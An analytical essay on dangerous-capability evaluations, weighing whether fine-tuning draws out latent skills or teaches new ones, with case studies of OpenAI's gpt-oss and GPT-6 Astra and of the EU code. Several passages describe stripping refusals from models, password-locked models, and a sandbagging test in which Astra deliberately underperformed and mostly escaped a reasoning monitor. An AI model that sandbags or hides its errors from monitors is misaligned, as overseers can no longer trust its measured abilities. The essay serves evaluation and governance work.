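One objection to teachability is that, with unlimited training, every model eventually looks dangerous. For example, training on a billion tokens of virology papers would probably raise almost any language model's score on a virology test.

The usual reply is to tie the budget to a realistic attacker, but that attacker's effort is hard to estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says a model's performance can always be improved somehow, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. It considers making more effort than a threat actor would, but calls this "likely too conservative" and leaves the right amount open.

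*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recommends describing the attacker before the evaluation begins, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. The description covers technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Existing descriptions vary a lot. Zhang quotes a policy in which the AI company Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute, while other developers write only of "low-skilled" actors.

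The conclusion can depend on the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* considers a novice with less than $30,000. If each good training example cost $50, the 500 examples for model B would cost $25,000, which some of these novices could afford. The 10,000 examples for model A would cost $500,000, more than any of them has.

Besides money, a novice would need to find people willing to write the examples, judge whether the answers were right and run the training. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and technical expertise, and conclude that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The UK AI Security Institute also considers attackers' ability to apply elicitation techniques separately from their knowledge of the subject, since someone may have one without the other.

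The evaluator's training data may also be better than the attacker's. Wang and Heckel point out that building a training set for a specialised test, such as one on clinical decisions, would require expensive work by experts. A curve based on such data could greatly overstate what a novice would achieve with examples copied from the internet. Evaluators could reduce this problem by drawing a second curve from data the attacker could realistically obtain.

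### What does the model add to the data?

Critics can also object that the training data may already contain the dangerous knowledge. Someone with 10,000 correct worked solutions could read them instead of fine-tuning a model on them. The people best able to collect such data also often need the model least.

A model can still help someone who has the data, by applying it to new problems faster or more reliably than they could. To find out how much it helps, the evaluator has to compare it with what the same person could do using the same data and existing tools:

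added score = S(new model) − S(best existing alternative)

If an attacker with 500 examples could fine-tune an older open-weight model to 55%, Model B would add only 5 points. If the best alternative reached 15%, Model B would add 45. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) makes this kind of comparison. It tests gpt-oss against other open-weight models and takes into account how much gpt-oss would add to existing technology.

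The alternative can also be a person with a search engine. Zhang describes a 2026 trial in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. A similar trial for fine-tuning would also need to give both groups the training examples, one to train a model and the other to study. Otherwise we would credit the model with knowledge that came from the examples.

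Zhang warns that marginal-risk results can mislead because evaluators often struggle to agree on a baseline. The baseline also rises as better models are released. If six successive open-weight releases each score 5 points higher than the best existing model, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but attackers end up 30 points better off. Evaluators can guard against this by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in a given year.

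### Costs that fall after the test

The amount of training a study used to reach a score is only an upper limit on the amount needed, because someone may find a way to reach the same score with less. The limit is likely to fall as training methods improve. If the number of examples needed halved every six months, the 10,000 that took model A to 40% would become 625 after two years, which an attacker might be able to collect even if 10,000 had been out of reach.

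Redwood proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can respond if a capability becomes too easy to obtain, but not once the weights are published, because nobody can recall them. Redwood also doubts that any developer could assemble a red team to match the whole machine learning research community, and suggests forecasting improvements as well as monitoring them. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments may help with such forecasts, since later models may easily do what takes great effort to elicit today.

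Whether a skill is latent or taught matters even for misuse. Suppose two models both need 500 examples to reach 60%, but one has the skill latently and the other lacks the knowledge. A single well-chosen prompt might get the first model to 60% without any training. Better training methods could reduce the number of examples the second model needs, but it would still have to get the missing knowledge from somewhere, such as documents in the prompt or a web search. This is a good reason to accept Donoway and colleagues' view that the barrier to teaching is more predictable. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights should therefore allow a larger safety margin for the model with the latent skill, even though both curves look the same today.

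## What do published dangerous-capability evaluations actually control for?

In 2025, before deciding whether to publish the weights of its two gpt-oss language models, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Once the weights were public, anyone could fine-tune the models, and an attacker could try the same. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper describing this work, gives an unusually full account of a developer fine-tuning its own model for a dangerous-capability test.

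### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first made a version that almost never refused, by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. They then trained specialised versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology training combined published and internal question sets, laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes, web-browsing tasks and the data used to remove refusals. OpenAI does not give the size of this dataset. The cybersecurity training used 264 hacking challenges from competitions.

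In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused them all, while the trained version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. But the trained version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version could break into the simulated networks without hints.

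OpenAI classifies a model as having "High" capability in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the weights.

### Which comparisons help to explain the gains?

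The most useful comparison is with the version that had only its refusals removed. Its training rewarded compliance and probably supplied little biology, so any gain was probably elicited. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it is not always clear whether it brings out hidden capabilities or restores lost ones. Restoration seems unlikely to explain much here, although a reward for helpfulness could also have favoured more accurate answers.

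The browsing tool complicates the split between elicited and taught, because a fact that the model looks up during a test was neither latent in its weights nor taught by the fine-tuning. An attacker with an internet connection would have the same advantage, so OpenAI had good reason to include the tool. To measure what was already in the weights, an evaluator would have to test each version without browsing.

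OpenAI also tested the models on 52 protocols that were not available online. Scientists with PhDs wrote up protocols they had used themselves, with three troubleshooting questions for each. The model can't have memorised the answers, but its training included finding mistakes in other protocols, so it could have learned general troubleshooting methods that helped with the new ones. For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on easier and unclassified challenges, used another benchmark to decide when to stop, and kept the professional challenges for the final test so that they would not choose a checkpoint by its test score.

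OpenAI also gave o4-mini, another of its models, the same training to remove refusals. It had roughly halved the biology-related data in gpt-oss's pretraining but not in o4-mini's. The two models still scored similarly on biology tests, and OpenAI concluded that the reduction had little effect. This is the closest the study comes to giving a second model all of gpt-oss's additional training. But o4-mini was not a weaker model, and it did not get the specialised biology training, so the comparison can't show how much that training taught gpt-oss.

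OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models either, and acknowledges that it therefore underestimates their worst-case capabilities. This is a cautious choice for judging the added risk of a release, because comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with untouched rivals probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. On four tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, its lead over DeepSeek's R1 model with browsing averaged only about 3 to 5 points. But because no rival received the same training, nobody can tell whether the data would have helped any model about as much.

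The study was meant to estimate what an attacker could achieve, and for that purpose OpenAI did not need to separate elicited gains from taught ones.

### How good were the demonstrations?

The flat cybersecurity scores could mean that gpt-oss lacked the skill or that the training failed to bring it out. The original model never refused these tasks, so refusals don't explain the scores. To see whether demonstrations would work better than rewards, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3. They also trained it on versions that gpt-oss had reworded, in case the original style was hard to imitate. Neither version helped, and none of the additional methods they tried added more than four points.

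They also estimated how far repeated attempts could take the model, using a modified version of the pass@k formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. Based on the fitted curve, the model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. This is an extrapolation, so the exact number is uncertain.

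Together, these checks make it less likely that gpt-oss was a much better hacker than it appeared, but they don't rule it out. Many of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches, and OpenAI acknowledges that better agent software might have improved its scores.

When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities in 2024, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that demonstrations from a weaker model may not bring out everything a stronger one can do. When they trained password-locked models on answers from a weaker Llama model, the locked models outperformed the Llama model but stayed below their own known level of ability. Claude 3 could similarly have outperformed the earlier Claude without showing its full ability.

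Weak demonstrations make a gain easier to interpret, because copying them would not explain success on tasks that the earlier Claude failed. Anthropic's choice therefore made the training less likely to teach the skill, but also made the test more likely to miss some of it.

### What do recent system cards report?

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a system card, a document published with a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the elicitation methods that eight companies reported for their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. The only extra training on the list is for "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with requests the model would normally refuse. OpenAI did not specify which tests of GPT-5 used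 such versions. The list has no elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a similar emphasis. It lists scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task) and prompting among OpenAI's methods, and describes the results as a lower bound that further fine-tuning might exceed. The capability assessment does not report fine-tuning Astra on the tested tasks, though OpenAI may have done so.

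The card does check carefully for refusals. On a 60-question test of practical biology knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. Counting every refusal or evasive answer as correct raised the score to 90%. These figures correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasions. If we exclude those 16 instead, Astra answered 38 of the remaining 44 correctly, or 86%. Both adjusted scores are above the threshold, and neither adjustment required training the model.

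OpenAI also used a helpful-only version of Astra for some tests of more advanced biology. On a test of predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45, both below the threshold of 0.75. On a protein test with a threshold of 0.60, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. Refusals therefore probably don't explain the low scores, but the comparison can't rule out other obstacles, such as an unfamiliar kind of task.

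OpenAI also tried to control for memorization. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that it had memorized some of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test using only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than the previous model, so memorization can't explain its whole advantage.

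Fine-tuning might have added most to the tests for sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Fine-tuning does not require an evaluator to rely on the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI does not report whether it would have restored the 16 points of lost accuracy.

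Anthropic's June 2026 release also makes it possible to test a model without some of its safeguards. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which is available to trusted partners, does not have them, so evaluators who test it won't mistake those blocks for a lack of capability.

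### What can outside evaluators do?

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) compares several versions of the same model checkpoint that differed only in their safeguards, including one with neither the model-level nor the system-level biological safeguards. Differences between the versions could therefore show what the safeguards did, but not how the model would improve if someone trained it on biology.

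Time is another constraint. SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. It received updated versions of the model only a week before the final report. Repeated fine-tuning runs on several datasets, and the same runs on a weaker model, would be hard to fit into that schedule.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its researchers a checklist for eliciting a model's abilities. They find and fix serious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques such as asking for step-by-step reasoning. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues can avoid repeating them. These steps mainly guard against missing an ability. They would not show whether an improvement from fine-tuning was elicited or taught.

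### What do the rules require?

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires signatories to match both the elicitation abilities of relevant misusers and the tools and software people are likely to use with the model. It suggests fine-tuning as one of several methods but doesn't specify how much data to use.

The code's definition of elicitation doesn't distinguish between bringing out an ability and teaching one. It covers work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities to measure the full range "that can likely be attained", which could include taught skills as well as latent ones. Neither the code's appendix on model evaluations nor its glossary calls for signatories to separate the two.

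The code expects rigorous evaluations, and its examples of good practice include controlling for confounding variables and keeping test data out of training. Format learning is a confounding variable if the evaluator claims that a model became better at biology, but not if the evaluator claims that an attacker could reach a certain score. Keeping the test questions out of the training data rules out only memorised answers.

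The table compares the two OpenAI documents with the code's evaluations appendix and glossary. "Not reported" means only that OpenAI does not mention the control there. OpenAI may still have used it.

| Control | gpt-oss study | GPT-6 Astra capability assessment | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the tested skill | Yes: 264 hacking challenges, plus biology data of unstated size | Not reported | Suggested as one method |
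| Check for refusals | Version with refusals removed | Adjusted scores and some helpful-only versions | Access to the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Held-out problems | Unpublished protocols and professional hacking challenges | Unpublished data and recent software flaws | Test data kept out of training |
| Same skill training for a weaker model | Not reported | Not reported | Not mentioned |
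| Learning curve | By training step, for biology | Not reported | Not mentioned |
| Training with an empty signal | Not reported | Not reported | Not mentioned |
| Repeated attempts | Yes | Yes, on some tests | Extra computation suggested |

The learning curve in the gpt-oss study shows the score on the long-form biology questions rising as training continued. Much of that rise could reflect growing willingness to answer, because the model initially refused most of the questions. A curve that started from the version without refusals would better show how quickly the model gained skill. OpenAI could also add the number of distinct examples at each point.

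Developers have also written their own rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card says that tests of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of changes a malicious party could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it seeks to use suitable scaffolding, computation and "other augmentations" in its evaluations, so that they also assess the systems people will probably build with a model, given the threats Google has identified. It says evaluations should be conservative because others may put much more effort into elicitation than its evaluators do. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into that than it does.

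Google defines its thresholds as the minimum capabilities that a model "must possess" to cause severe harm, but its evaluations also cover systems that people could build from the model. If an attacker could teach the model a missing skill, whether it had crossed a threshold could depend on whether evaluators judged the model itself or the systems built from it. Separating elicited gains from taught ones would show when this happens, but the framework's section on assessing risk before safeguards contains no instruction to do so.

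The EU code has a similar gap in its rules for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. Such models can qualify for lighter requirements, such as an exemption from outside evaluation. To qualify, a model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks. If developers run those benchmarks without fine-tuning, a model could pass and still be much easier to teach than the reference model. The code also requires that no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk, which could cover ease of teaching, but only if someone has measured it.
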